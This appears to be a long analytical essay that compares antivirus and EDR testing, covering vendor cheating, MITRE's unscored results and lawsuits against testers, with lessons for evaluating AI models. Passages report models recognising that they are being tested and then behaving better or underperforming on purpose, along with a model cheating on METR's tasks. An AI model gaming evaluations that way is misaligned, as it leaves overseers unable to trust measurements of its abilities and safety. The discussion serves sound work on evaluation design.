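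This works well for a leaderboard that can test the public version soon afterwards. Llama 4 was particularly easy to check because anyone could download and run the released model. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so outsiders can see the answers but can't confirm which model produced them. An evaluator then has to trust the developer's written confirmation, though it can repeat its tests after release and look for differences too large to be chance. For example, Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 after release and measured a much lower score than OpenAI had announced, though under different conditions.

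Safety evaluators have a harder job because the model they test before release is often unfinished. A developer may have good reasons to keep training it, so a difference between the tested and released versions does not prove misconduct, but it can still make the evaluation misleading. Evaluators also have to watch for the opposite of what Meta did, because a developer that wants a low score for dangerous capability could submit a weaker version or one that refuses more often. Revoking the result would do little in that case. An antivirus vendor can lose an award that helps sell its product, but a safety evaluation usually gives no award, and the developer can keep offering the model after the report is withdrawn.

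### Default settings and harnesses

AV-Comparatives tests consumer products with their default settings because surveys show that most home users keep them. According to its *FAQ*, the lab makes one exception by switching on detection of potentially unwanted programs, a grey area between malware and ordinary software, but it leaves these programs out of the score. Vendors may configure their business products for AV-Comparatives' tests, as they did for MITRE's 2024 round, because a company's administrators would normally adjust the settings too.

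Virus Bulletin also stays close to the defaults. Its *VB100 Procedures* lets vendors propose changes, but the lab can reject any that would make the report less relevant to readers, and it publishes substantial deviations. If the labs had applied this disclosure rule to Qihoo's declaration, readers would have known which engine was running. In 2017, AV-TEST was even clearer, testing Qihoo's two configurations separately and giving each its own line in the results.

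An AI model on its own has no default configuration in this sense. A long task requires a harness, and developers, customers and attackers all build different ones. The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

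The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference reflects the harness, not progress over time. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, meaning it had almost nothing left to gain. Someone who saw only one score would get a very different idea of the model depending on which score it was, although nobody concealed anything.

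The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. A customer who can use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher score. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should also look for the best harness, since an attacker has no reason to stick to a standard one. The antivirus rule about defaults therefore suits tests of ordinary use, but applying it to tests of dangerous capability would be a mistake.

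The rule that does carry over is to publish the test settings and, when they affect the score, more than one result, as METR did with its three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Otherwise a developer could quote the higher score when selling a model and the lower one when arguing that it is safe.

### Tencent's list of file names

A vendor can also give testers and customers the same product but design it to score well on the test. Antivirus programs slow computers down because they check files as other programs open them, and AV-TEST awards more points to products that cause less slowdown. In early 2015 a product from Tencent, the Chinese internet company, became much faster from one month to the next.

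Andreas Marx, the head of AV-TEST, explained in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's scanner skipped every program the lab used in its speed test, recognising each by its file name. Some of these programs were as common as Acrobat Reader, but others were less widely used. Each month, the list of skipped programs grew by exactly those in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed its programs and ran the test again, Tencent's product was significantly slower.

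Skipping files by name is also dangerous, because malware given one of the listed names can get past the scanner. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin suggested that Tencent had kept up with the lab through the data its product constantly sent back from users' computers, which made it very difficult to keep test material secret.

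In a statement reproduced in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, the labs said they had found these changes in all recent public versions and that the changes brought normal users minimal benefit. They announced that they would revoke all the affected awards from 2015. Reports differ about which awards were revoked. iTnews wrote that Virus Bulletin revoked all of Tencent's certifications for the year, while a Tencent manager said AV-Comparatives had promised to let the company keep its awards there because the problem had not affected that lab's tests.

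In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He, 2015), the manager, Wu Bo, said that Tencent, unlike Qihoo, had submitted exactly what its users got, and that giving up a little security for a lot of speed was worthwhile. The labs agreed that users got the same version. The trade-off would be reasonable if Tencent had chosen the programs its users ran most, but the list changed each month to match the lab's choice of programs, and users had no reason to change theirs at the same time.

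A commenter on Cluley's article, who said he had helped develop antivirus software 25 years earlier, blamed the labs instead. He argued that they could have taken a few seconds to change the file names before every test, and that a test of security products should assume vendors are devious. AV-TEST's own experiment showed that he was right about the remedy. But a weakness in the test doesn't excuse a vendor that leaves its users less safe to exploit it. In *Why we cannot tolerate unethical behavior in the anti-malware industry*, AMTSO's board called revoking awards a viable approach and supported naming offenders publicly. AMTSO's members include vendors, so this was not only the testers' view.

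### Test problems in the training data

The AI counterpart of Tencent's list is contamination, which is training a model on the test problems or their answers. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident, because models are trained on enormous collections of text and many test problems are on the public internet.

OpenAI audited two sets of coding problems in 2026, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems drawn from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

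OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected a perfect programmer's solution every time, the programmer would score only about 84% on the full set. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could do better, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but its audit cast doubt on its own past scores as well as its rivals'.

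Contamination is harder to prove than Tencent's trick. AV-TEST could read the list of names in the product, but a model contains no such list, and a correct answer looks much the same whether the model memorized it or worked it out. Evaluators can still adapt the experiment with the renamed programs by changing the names, numbers or wording of a problem without making it harder, then checking whether the model does worse. A large drop suggests that the model had learned the original problem. But if it had also learned the method behind the answer, changing the wording would not reveal the contamination.

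To keep vendors from preparing their products for a test, antivirus labs mostly use samples that the vendors have not seen. In its Real-World Protection Test, AV-Comparatives runs most malware within minutes of finding it, and on all the products at once so that no vendor has more time to prepare than another. If Virus Bulletin has had to share samples with a vendor while fixing a technical fault, it may postpone the test until it has new samples.

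AI evaluators can do this too, but while criminals supply antivirus labs with new malware every day, an expert may need many hours to write a good new mathematics or programming problem. The problem may also stay secret only briefly, because evaluators who test a model on the developer's computers have to send it the questions, much as the labs' own machines may have sent data to Tencent. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the evaluator usually can't check. The held-back problems that Epoch prepared for FrontierMath are therefore useful mainly at first, and evaluators have to budget for replacements.

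### The best of 27 attempts

A vendor can gain from repeated testing even if it doesn't change its product. Test results depend partly on luck, so a vendor that has the same product tested several times and publishes the best result will usually make the product look better than it is.

Suppose that several attempts are equally good and that their scores vary by chance according to a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each attempt then has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977⁵, or about 11%, with five independent attempts, and about 46% with 27. The average best score rises with the number of attempts as follows.

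| Number of attempts | Average advantage of the best, in standard deviations | Advantage in rating points, if one standard deviation is 13.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 28 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so it doesn't take dozens to get a misleading result.

The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena by researchers including Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Sara Hooker. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few developers could test many variants privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta was the most extreme case, testing 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The researchers had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, to the leaderboard and noticed that the site showed it to voters less often than its commercial competitors.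 They say, in a passage Willison quotes, that they learned about the private tests when they asked why. They were therefore competitors with a complaint about the site, but that doesn't make their count wrong.

Arena answered that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as there was capacity, and that larger companies naturally submitted more. It also disputed the claim that the same model could receive substantially different scores. In the example it discussed, one model scored 1069 (±27) and then 1054 (± about 20). Arena was right that these scores do not show a real difference.

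But Arena's margins also show how much a developer could gain from luck. If they are the usual 95% intervals, a margin of 27 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13.8, the value in the table. A developer that submitted 27 equally good variants and kept the best would then gain about 28 points on average by luck. With the narrower margin of 20 points, it would still gain about 20 points.

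This doesn't mean that Meta gained 28 points, because its variants were probably not equally good, and choosing a better model is an ordinary part of development. In a statement on X, which The Decoder quoted, Arena's operators argued that it is good if private testing helps developers find out what people prefer. The problem arises when a developer uses the same votes to choose a variant and to advertise it. If the leaderboard collected new votes for the chosen model and published only those, the part of the score due to luck would disappear on average and any real improvement would remain. New votes would not help if the developer never released the chosen variant, which was the main problem with Llama 4.

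Security testers have for years limited vendors' ability to publish only their best results. SE Labs, for example, makes vendors decide before a comparative test starts whether to publish their results. Virus Bulletin does not let a vendor withdraw once the lab has started collecting data, except in extraordinary cases such as a serious testing error. Large samples also reduce how much a vendor can gain by picking its best result. If a product misses an average of 50 out of 10,000 independent samples, chance would typically change that number by about seven. The best of 27 tests would then show about 36 misses, a protection rate of 99.64% instead of 99.50%.

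These rules apply to AI with little change. An evaluator can agree with the developer before the test on which result it will publish, and can report how many variants it tested. These precautions also matter for safety evaluations, where the developer may want the lowest score. A developer that ordered five equally good evaluations of a dangerous skill and published only the lowest score would understate the skill by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The number of attempts is easy to report, but a developer that uses several evaluators may be the only one who knows the total.

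### When the model notices the test

While investigating Qihoo, the labs found that products from Baidu and Tencent contained flags, or markers in the code, with the names of testing labs. Qihoo's products had similar flags. The flags were a sign that the products might behave differently depending on where they ran. The labs found no evidence that the flags gave the products a significant advantage, and in some cases they seemed to put the products at a disadvantage. The labs accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations.

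A programmer has to write such a flag, and an investigator can find it, but an AI model can work out from the text of a task that it is probably being tested, even if nobody intended it to. An invented company, a convenient chance to misbehave or a question in the style of an exam may be enough. The model may then behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose. Antivirus labs know this problem from malware, which often stays inactive on a computer that looks like a researcher's, but the products they test do not reason about their situation.

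Researchers have measured this ability in different ways. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for the human comparison group, and guessing would give 50%. Anthropic instead counted a model's spontaneous remarks that it might be in a test. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated check of the model's behaviour.

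These two rates can't be compared directly, because a model that answers correctly when asked may not otherwise consider the question, and one that says nothing may still have noticed. Both figures also come from models that are at least about a year old. More importantly, neither shows how much the models changed their behaviour as a result. To measure this, evaluators have to vary the clues while keeping the task the same, as AV-TEST did with its file names. This is harder with a model because nobody has a complete list of the clues it uses.

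The public version of a model can recognise a test just as well as a version supplied for evaluation, so buying it does not solve the problem. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but they will need better scenarios as models get better at spotting tests. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use after release, but the developer usually holds the records of that use, which contain customers' private conversations.

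## Results published without a score

Most antivirus labs turn their results into a percentage, a number of points or an award. MITRE instead publishes what each product did at every stage of a simulated attack and leaves readers to decide which product did best. MITRE therefore doesn't have to choose for buyers with different needs. But someone, often a vendor, usually works out a score anyway.

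### How MITRE runs a test

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which companies install to record activity on their computers and alert security staff to attacks. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. It distinguishes tactics (an attacker's aims, such as obtaining passwords) from techniques (ways of achieving those aims).

MITRE bases each round on real attackers and announces the threat months ahead. In January 2024, for example, MITRE (2024) invited vendors to a round on ransomware and North Korean attacks on Apple computers, with results due at the end of the year. Vendors receive a document on the test's scope, but they do not know which techniques will be picked from it, as MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, explains in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*. Even so, IT-Administrator's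 *EDR und XDR*, from the German trade press, calls the evaluation an open-book test.

MITRE then builds a network and attacks it with the group's known tools, in a realistic order. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one attack from the 2022 round. It began with an emailed Word document containing hidden code that downloaded malware. The malware contacted the attackers' server, changed Windows settings so that it would keep running, listed the active programs and fetched a second program to look for passwords in Outlook. MITRE splits attacks like this into small actions called sub-steps, and the 2022 round had 109 of them.

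During the detection test, nobody stops the attack, so MITRE can see how a product responds to all of it. In 2022, MITRE put the response to each sub-step into one of five categories.

| Category | What the product provided |
|---|---|
| None | No data about the event |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, but no judgement that it was malicious |
| General | An alert that something malicious had happened |
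| Tactic | An alert that also gave the attacker's aim |
| Technique | An alert that gave both the aim and the method |

MITRE counts everything from telemetry upwards as "visibility" and everything above telemetry as "analytic coverage". In a separate protection test, the products may block the attack, and MITRE records where they do.

Vendors may change their products' settings during the detection test. MITRE marks detections that arrive late or appear only after such a change, but still publishes them. As IT-Administrator points out, a detection that follows a settings change shows that the vendor can adjust the product to catch an attack it knows about. That helps a customer only if someone on the customer's side can make the same adjustments.

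Finally, MITRE processes the results and publishes them after hearing the vendors' comments. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* tells vendors not to expect "scores, rankings, or ratings", because MITRE examines each product's own approach to detection. SC Media wrote that the evaluations are meant to show how a product works rather than how well it works.

### Several winners from one set of results

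Vendors declare victory even when the results are published without a score. Within minutes of MITRE publishing the results of a round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, one vendor emailed Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, to say it had "dominated" the test.

CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of that round. Shen and colleagues checked the claim against MITRE's data and found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the 174 sub-steps that made up those steps. It recorded the other 152 (87%) but raised no alarm for 88 of them, so it raised an alarm for only 37% of all sub-steps. The 100% figure can still be correct if CrowdStrike counted a step as detected when its product recorded any part of it.

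In 2022 SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109, or 99% analytic coverage. According to Techzine, it was the only vendor to do so. Yet TechSpective (2022) wrote that Cybereason had achieved the best results in the history of MITRE's evaluations, with higher percentages than any other participant. The article urged readers to look at MITRE's website instead of listening to marketing. It also invited them to a Cybereason webinar.

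Three vendors claimed scores of 100% the next year. Only Palo Alto Networks claimed it on the stricter count, which required an alert for every sub-step. CrowdStrike and Microsoft included sub-steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. All three products had done well, since Techzine gives an average of 73% for that year. But a buyer who saw the three advertisements would have needed to know MITRE's categories to understand that the scores did not all measure the same thing.

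In a disclaimer that Forrester quotes, MITRE Engenuity responded that other organisations may publish their own interpretations of the data, but that it does not endorse or validate them. This protects MITRE's neutrality and leaves buyers to work out which vendor is right.

### An example with three products

Choosing a winner is hard even if everyone counts honestly. Suppose three products face an attack with 100 sub-steps, mixed with harmless activity that should not raise an alarm.

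| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-steps missed | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Sub-steps logged without an alert | 58 | 12 | 25 |
| Alerts without an explanation | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Alerts that explain the attack | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Total sub-steps seen | 98 | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms | 20 | 35 | 2 |

Vendor A can advertise the best visibility, vendor B the most alerts that explain the attack, and vendor C the fewest false alarms. All three claims are true, and each matters to some buyers. A company with its own investigators may want A's complete records to reconstruct an attack afterwards. A company with one overworked administrator may be better off with C's product, because the administrator would soon start ignoring B's alerts.

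To rank the products, a tester has to decide how heavily to penalize false alarms. If it gives one point for each alert that explains the attack and deducts *k* points for each false alarm, B scores 70 − 35*k* and C scores 50 − 2*k*. B wins if *k* is below about 0.61, and C wins if it is above that. A cannot win, because this formula gives no credit for logging an event.

The test results cannot determine *k*, because it depends on how many alerts a company's staff can investigate. MITRE therefore has a good reason not to rank the products. But buyers still have to choose a product, and those who rely on a vendor's percentage are accepting that vendor's formula, probably without noticing.

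### What the counts leave out

Shen and colleagues re-analysed about 16,400 detection results from MITRE's first four rounds. They thought counting sub-steps one by one missed the important question of whether a product could follow an attack from beginning to end.

To find out, they drew a map of the attacks in the 2022 round, linking two sub-steps if one started the program that carried out the other, or if one wrote a file that the other read. Then they removed the sub-steps that a given product had missed and checked whether the map split into more pieces. The attack involved six computers, so a product that could follow all of it should have produced six connected chains, or five if it did not work on the one Linux machine. Of the 30 products, 25 produced the expected number, while Rapid7's map split into 13 pieces.

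The maps show that some sub-steps matter much more than others. In the Word attack, a product that missed the loading of one malicious file could hardly connect the attacker's preparations with what came afterwards, while missing the loading of another made no difference to the chain. Both misses lower the percentage of sub-steps detected by the same amount.

A total can also leave out when each product blocked an attack. In two of the 2022 protection tests, 21 of 22 products eventually blocked the attack. In the Word attack, 19 had blocked it by the time the researchers considered the malicious intent obvious. In the stolen-password attack, only about half had blocked it by that point, and the rest did so only once the attacker was already collecting information about the system. The researchers chose these cut-off points by hand, so others might choose different ones, but the difference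 is large.

Shen and colleagues also proposed their own score, which they call confidence. A product gets four points for each detection at the technique level, three for tactic, two for general and one for telemetry. They divide the total by four times the number of sub-steps the product detected, so a product gets 100% if all its detections were at the technique level. If all the explanatory alerts in the invented table were at the technique level, A would score 51%, B 86% and C 72%.

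This score measures how informative a product's detections are, but it would make a poor overall grade because it ignores the sub-steps a product missed. A product that detected only ten of the 100 and explained all ten would get 100% and score higher than B. The researchers say they chose the weights by intuition, and they meant the score to be read alongside other measures, including one for detections that came without delay and needed no change of settings. An independent score is easier to trust than a vendor's, but it still depends on someone's judgement about what to count.

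### False alarms and perfect results

MITRE changed the test in 2024. In its call for participation, MITRE Engenuity (2024) promised to include background noise and report false-positive rates. It also removed the telemetry category, so a product could no longer earn credit just by logging a sub-step. Vendors could therefore no longer use the count that CrowdStrike and Microsoft had used the year before.

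William Booth, who managed MITRE's evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Techzine reports that some had chosen settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts. IT-Administrator cites a Forrester count of more than a million alerts from one product in three scenarios. No security team could work with that many alerts. But MITRE had not said how much a false alarm should count against a product, so a vendor could accept the noise and advertise the detections.

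Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* argued that a perfect result could be a bad sign. Some techniques in the test are things ordinary users do, such as opening a Unix command window. MITRE itself used AppleScript both as an attack technique and to generate harmless background activity. A product that raised an alert every time would do well in the test but annoy office users with frequent false alarms. SecurityWeek quotes Forrester as saying that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing only the results that suited them, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

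Vendors also accused each other of presenting the results misleadingly. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* complained that some rivals left out smaller vendors that had beaten them, or compared themselves with companies that had not taken part. Cynet was one of the smaller participants and stood to gain from the complaint, but readers can check it against the published results.

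The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a group of cybercriminals, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection and 100% protection with no false positives. Sophos reported that it had missed no sub-steps. Techzine wrote that the average was almost 100%, which it considered too high for a good test.

IT-Administrator's results were very different. It counted only alerts at the tactic or technique level that had not needed a change of settings. By that count, three of the 11 products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps without a false alarm, but the median was 33 and the weakest product detected 10. One product got no credit for any of the 62 sub-steps in the Scattered Spider attack, which relied heavily on cloud services, but caught 23 of the 28 in the other attack. Techzine's average must measure something different. IT-Administrator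 gives its rules, so readers can repeat the count, but Techzine does not explain its calculation.

If IT-Administrator's count is right, the top three products had both the most detections and the fewest false alarms, so no value of *k* would put another product ahead of them. MITRE could have said that without choosing a weight, even if it refused to rank the products that were strong on one measure and weak on the other.

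Products with identical claims can still differ in ways that matter to buyers. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike's product generated only a handful of detections per scenario because it combined related alerts into a single case. Sophos's product generated hundreds, though some might not have appeared on an analyst's screen. It was also one of three products that blocked harmless activity in a test where there was nothing to block.

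MITRE publishes raw results, but it still has to judge which actions count as part of the attack. In 2025 it dropped one of its seven protection tests because legitimate administrative work was too hard to tell apart from the attacker's.

### The vendors who left

MITRE's first round, in 2018, had 12 participants. Participation later fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025, almost entirely after 2023. Techzine counts 29 participants in 2023 and 19 in 2024, though other sources put the 2023 figure at 30 or 31.

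Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, the best-known vendors to withdraw in 2025, all said they wanted to use their staff and money for product development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Microsoft was still using the test to advertise its product in December 2024. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that MITRE had also let its annual meeting with vendors lapse. That meeting had helped set the goals for each round.

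Others blamed the marketing. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, wrote on LinkedIn that the evaluations had become "vendor theater" and that companies were spending heavily on publicity instead of security. About three months later, CrowdStrike announced its own perfect results.

The way vendors advertised their results may also have made entering less worthwhile, though none of the three vendors gave this as a reason for withdrawing. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) withdrew, it said it had achieved 100% technique-level detections in the previous two rounds, without delays or changes of settings. Another perfect result would have added little to that record, especially with competitors advertising 100% on easier measures, while a single bad one would have been embarrassing.

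In September 2026 Palo Alto Networks was still taking part in outside testing, as one of the vendors in PIVOT, a new programme run by SE Labs. The others included Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that SE Labs will distinguish between products that noticed an attack, products that stopped it before it did much harm, and products that noticed it but let the attacker carry on. Before publication, analysts from Forrester and Gartner will examine the evidence and add their own interpretation, so SE Labs isn't leaving that to the vendors. The results are due in January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the programme will lead to more careful advertisements.

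MITRE has tried to win vendors back. In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes plans to discuss the design and metrics of the 2026 round more with vendors and users. In February MITRE (2026) set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme. The policy on ranking appears unchanged. The 2026 results were not out in early October, but the previous year's did not appear until 10 December.

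Vendors have not changed how they talk about the evaluations either. In May, the Canadian vendor Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part again, and its chief executive praised the evaluations as a chance "to separate reality from marketing". The press release also advertised detections across 100% of the attack steps in the company's previous evaluation.

### METR's three figures for one model

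AI evaluators also have to decide what to count. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in some attempts. METR gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating.

Each obvious way to score an attempt in which the model cheated has a flaw. An evaluator that counts cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have managed the task honestly, while one that counts it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving these attempts out can also make the model look better than it is, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot do otherwise, and the evaluator would then be removing mostly failures.

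METR handled this better than MITRE in one respect, because it calculated the alternative figures itself and published them together. Readers of MITRE's results usually see only the count that a vendor has chosen. But people can still quote METR's figures one at a time, citing 270 hours to warn about the model or 11.3 hours to play down the danger. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from different harnesses, can be quoted the same way.

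METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. The figures are probably most useful for showing that this model's time horizon depends enormously on how one treats cheating. A single score would have hidden this, and an average of the three would be meaningless.

### Score, pass mark or written conclusion

MITRE's experience is a good argument for testers to publish a score. Without one, vendors still compared themselves with each other, and each could choose which count to use after seeing the results. If a tester fixes and publishes its scoring formula beforehand, readers can check vendors' advertisements against the score. Most readers also need help interpreting results. Forrester says that many of the security professionals it speaks to struggle to interpret MITRE's, and a member of parliament reading an AI evaluation would find it even harder.

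One reasonable objection to a score is that it depends on a choice, such as the value of *k*, that may not suit every reader. Another is that readers may use it to make comparisons that the data cannot support. Clancy warned against comparing MITRE's results across years because each round imitates different attackers, and AI evaluators have the same problem whenever they replace old tasks with harder ones. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* defended the lack of a ranking on the grounds that the imitated attackers are well known, so detecting them should be "the floor for what security products can do".

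Vendors will adjust their products to whatever earns points, which is another common objection to scoring, but they also did this for MITRE's tests, which awarded no official points. A good score should therefore account for what a vendor might let get worse in order to raise it, above all the number of false alarms. The same applies to tests of an AI model's safeguards. An evaluator can count how many attacks got through and how many legitimate requests the model refused, and publish both numbers next to any combined score.

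A pass mark is simpler for readers. In its 2026 test of business products against 50 attacks, AV-Comparatives required a combined result of 92% to pass. Its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names the 11 products that passed but not the three that failed. In another test that year, AV-Comparatives (2026) again listed only the certified products. Vendors have less to fear from a test that does not name failures, which may help the lab attract them. But a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never entered, and a product just above the mark looks the same as one far above it.

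Copying this practice would be a bad idea when testing AI models for dangerous abilities. If evaluators named only the models that passed, the public wouldn't hear about the ones it most needs to know about. Setting a pass mark for a dangerous ability also means deciding how much risk other people should accept, and knowing how to measure a model gives evaluators no special authority to decide that. They can still report whether a model seems to have crossed a threshold set by the developer or a government, and how sure they are.

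An evaluator can instead publish a written conclusion with clear limits. It might report that two experts spent a week trying to make a model break into a certain kind of network and failed, and that they did not try other networks or train the model further. Readers can then see what would have to change for the conclusion to stop being true, which they can't learn from a score of 35%. A written conclusion also suits a young science better than a grade does. The AI Security Institute made a similar point when it declined to certify systems as safe.

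But an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill can soften its wording, writing "limited evidence" where a less dependent one would write "some evidence", and it's hard to prove either wrong. Written conclusions are also hard to compare between models, and developers can quote them selectively, as vendors do with MITRE's results. Even if the developer hasn't asked for any finding to be removed, "The evaluators failed to break in" sounds much more reassuring without the part about the week and the other networks.

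Evaluators can use more than one of these forms. For safeguards, where they can count many attacks, a score with a published formula is useful if the separate counts come with it. For dangerous abilities, a written conclusion should come first, with the figures and the effect of any disputed choice directly below it. In both cases the evaluator should write the short summary itself, because when MITRE left this to the vendors, they wrote "100%". The evaluator should also ask the developer to agree, before the test begins, to quote the summary whole.

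## Licence terms and lawsuits against testers

A tester can in principle buy a product on sale, test it and publish the result, but customers usually buy a licence to use the software, and the vendor writes the terms. A vendor that dislikes a result can claim that the tester broke those terms or took trade secrets, and ask a court to block publication. Without going to court, it can also pressure the reseller that supplied the tester's copy.

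These claims mostly do not depend on whether the test was sound. Whether a tester kept to its contracts also does not show whether it was right about the product. In security, a test was once removed from the internet after a vendor's threat, although nobody had shown the test to be wrong. In another case, a tester defeated a vendor's request for an injunction but later admitted that its result was inaccurate.

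### A licence that banned reviews

A benchmark-ban clause, also called a DeWitt clause, is a licence term that forbids users to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Network Associates, which then sold McAfee's security products, put one on many of its disks and on its download page. The clause forbade customers to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without permission.

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, programs that filter the traffic entering a network. It included Gauntlet, although the product's maker, Network Associates, had apparently refused permission. Network Associates disliked the result and protested, quoting the clause.

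New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company. In *People v. Network Associates, Inc* (2003), Judge Marilyn Shafer of the New York County Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that the clause was deceptive. It presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement in the box contained no such ban and stated that it was the complete contract. A careful customer who read both could conclude that the ban came from some law outside the contract. Spitzer did not have to show that any customer had believed this, only that the wording could deceive people.

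Network Associates replied that it had never enforced the clause or refused anyone permission, which is hard to reconcile with the magazine's experience. It also said such terms were normal in the industry and submitted other companies' licences as evidence. The judge barred it from using the clause and ordered it to notify the attorney general 30 days before it restricted reviews again. Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents for each violation, but the judge left the amount open until the company had counted the copies it had sold with the clause.

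The ruling was of limited help to testers. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) points out that the judge objected to the misleading way Network Associates had presented its benchmark ban, and did not declare such bans unenforceable in general. A vendor could avoid most of the problem by putting the ban in the licence agreement itself.

Vendors argue that these clauses make reviews more accurate, because a reviewer who has to ask first will get the latest version and the right documentation. But Network Associates didn't need a ban for this. In its replacement text, the company warned that its products changed often and asked testers to contact it before a test to check that they had the right version. A ban adds only the power to block a review, which a vendor is most likely to use against a bad one.

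A 2002 amendment to a model law on software contracts made bans on public discussion unenforceable for finished software on general sale. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by 2003. Vendors could still sue over trade secrets, defamation and commercial disparagement (damaging false statements about a product). It was doubtful whether the amendment protected magazine reviewers, who might not count as end users.

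### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to privately test Falcon, its protection software for company computers. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and NSS tested again. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), one complaint was that the tests had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. During talks about a third round, NSS told CrowdStrike that it was also planning a public test. NSS got a copy of Falcon for the public test through a reseller, Constellation. CrowdStrike said its contract with Constellation barred the reseller from letting anyone else use the product and prohibited "any competitive analysis".

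NSS planned to present its results on 14 February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February and asked for an injunction to stop NSS, before any trial, from publishing the test or anything else about CrowdStrike. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused on 13 February in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017). NSS published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017).

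To get the injunction, CrowdStrike had to show that it would probably win the case, that waiting would do it irreparable harm, that the order would not do NSS greater harm, and that the order would serve the public. The judge ruled against it on all four points. CrowdStrike's chances of winning depended on three claims.

| Claim | What CrowdStrike had to show | What the judge found |
|---|---|---|
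| Breach of contract | NSS broke an obligation and CrowdStrike suffered damage | No convincing sign that NSS had used confidential information from the private tests in the public one |
| Interference with a contract | NSS knew of Constellation's contract, deliberately helped to break it without justification, and caused harm | No evidence that NSS knew the terms, and any breach had already happened, so there was nothing left to stop |
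| Misuse of trade secrets | NSS acquired, used or disclosed a secret through improper means | The report covered how well Falcon worked and did not disclose how it worked |

CrowdStrike's contract claim looked stronger on one point, that NSS had not returned or destroyed its copy of Falcon after the private tests, as the contract required. But the judge wrote that money could make up for this later, and that the harm CrowdStrike feared would come from the public report anyway.

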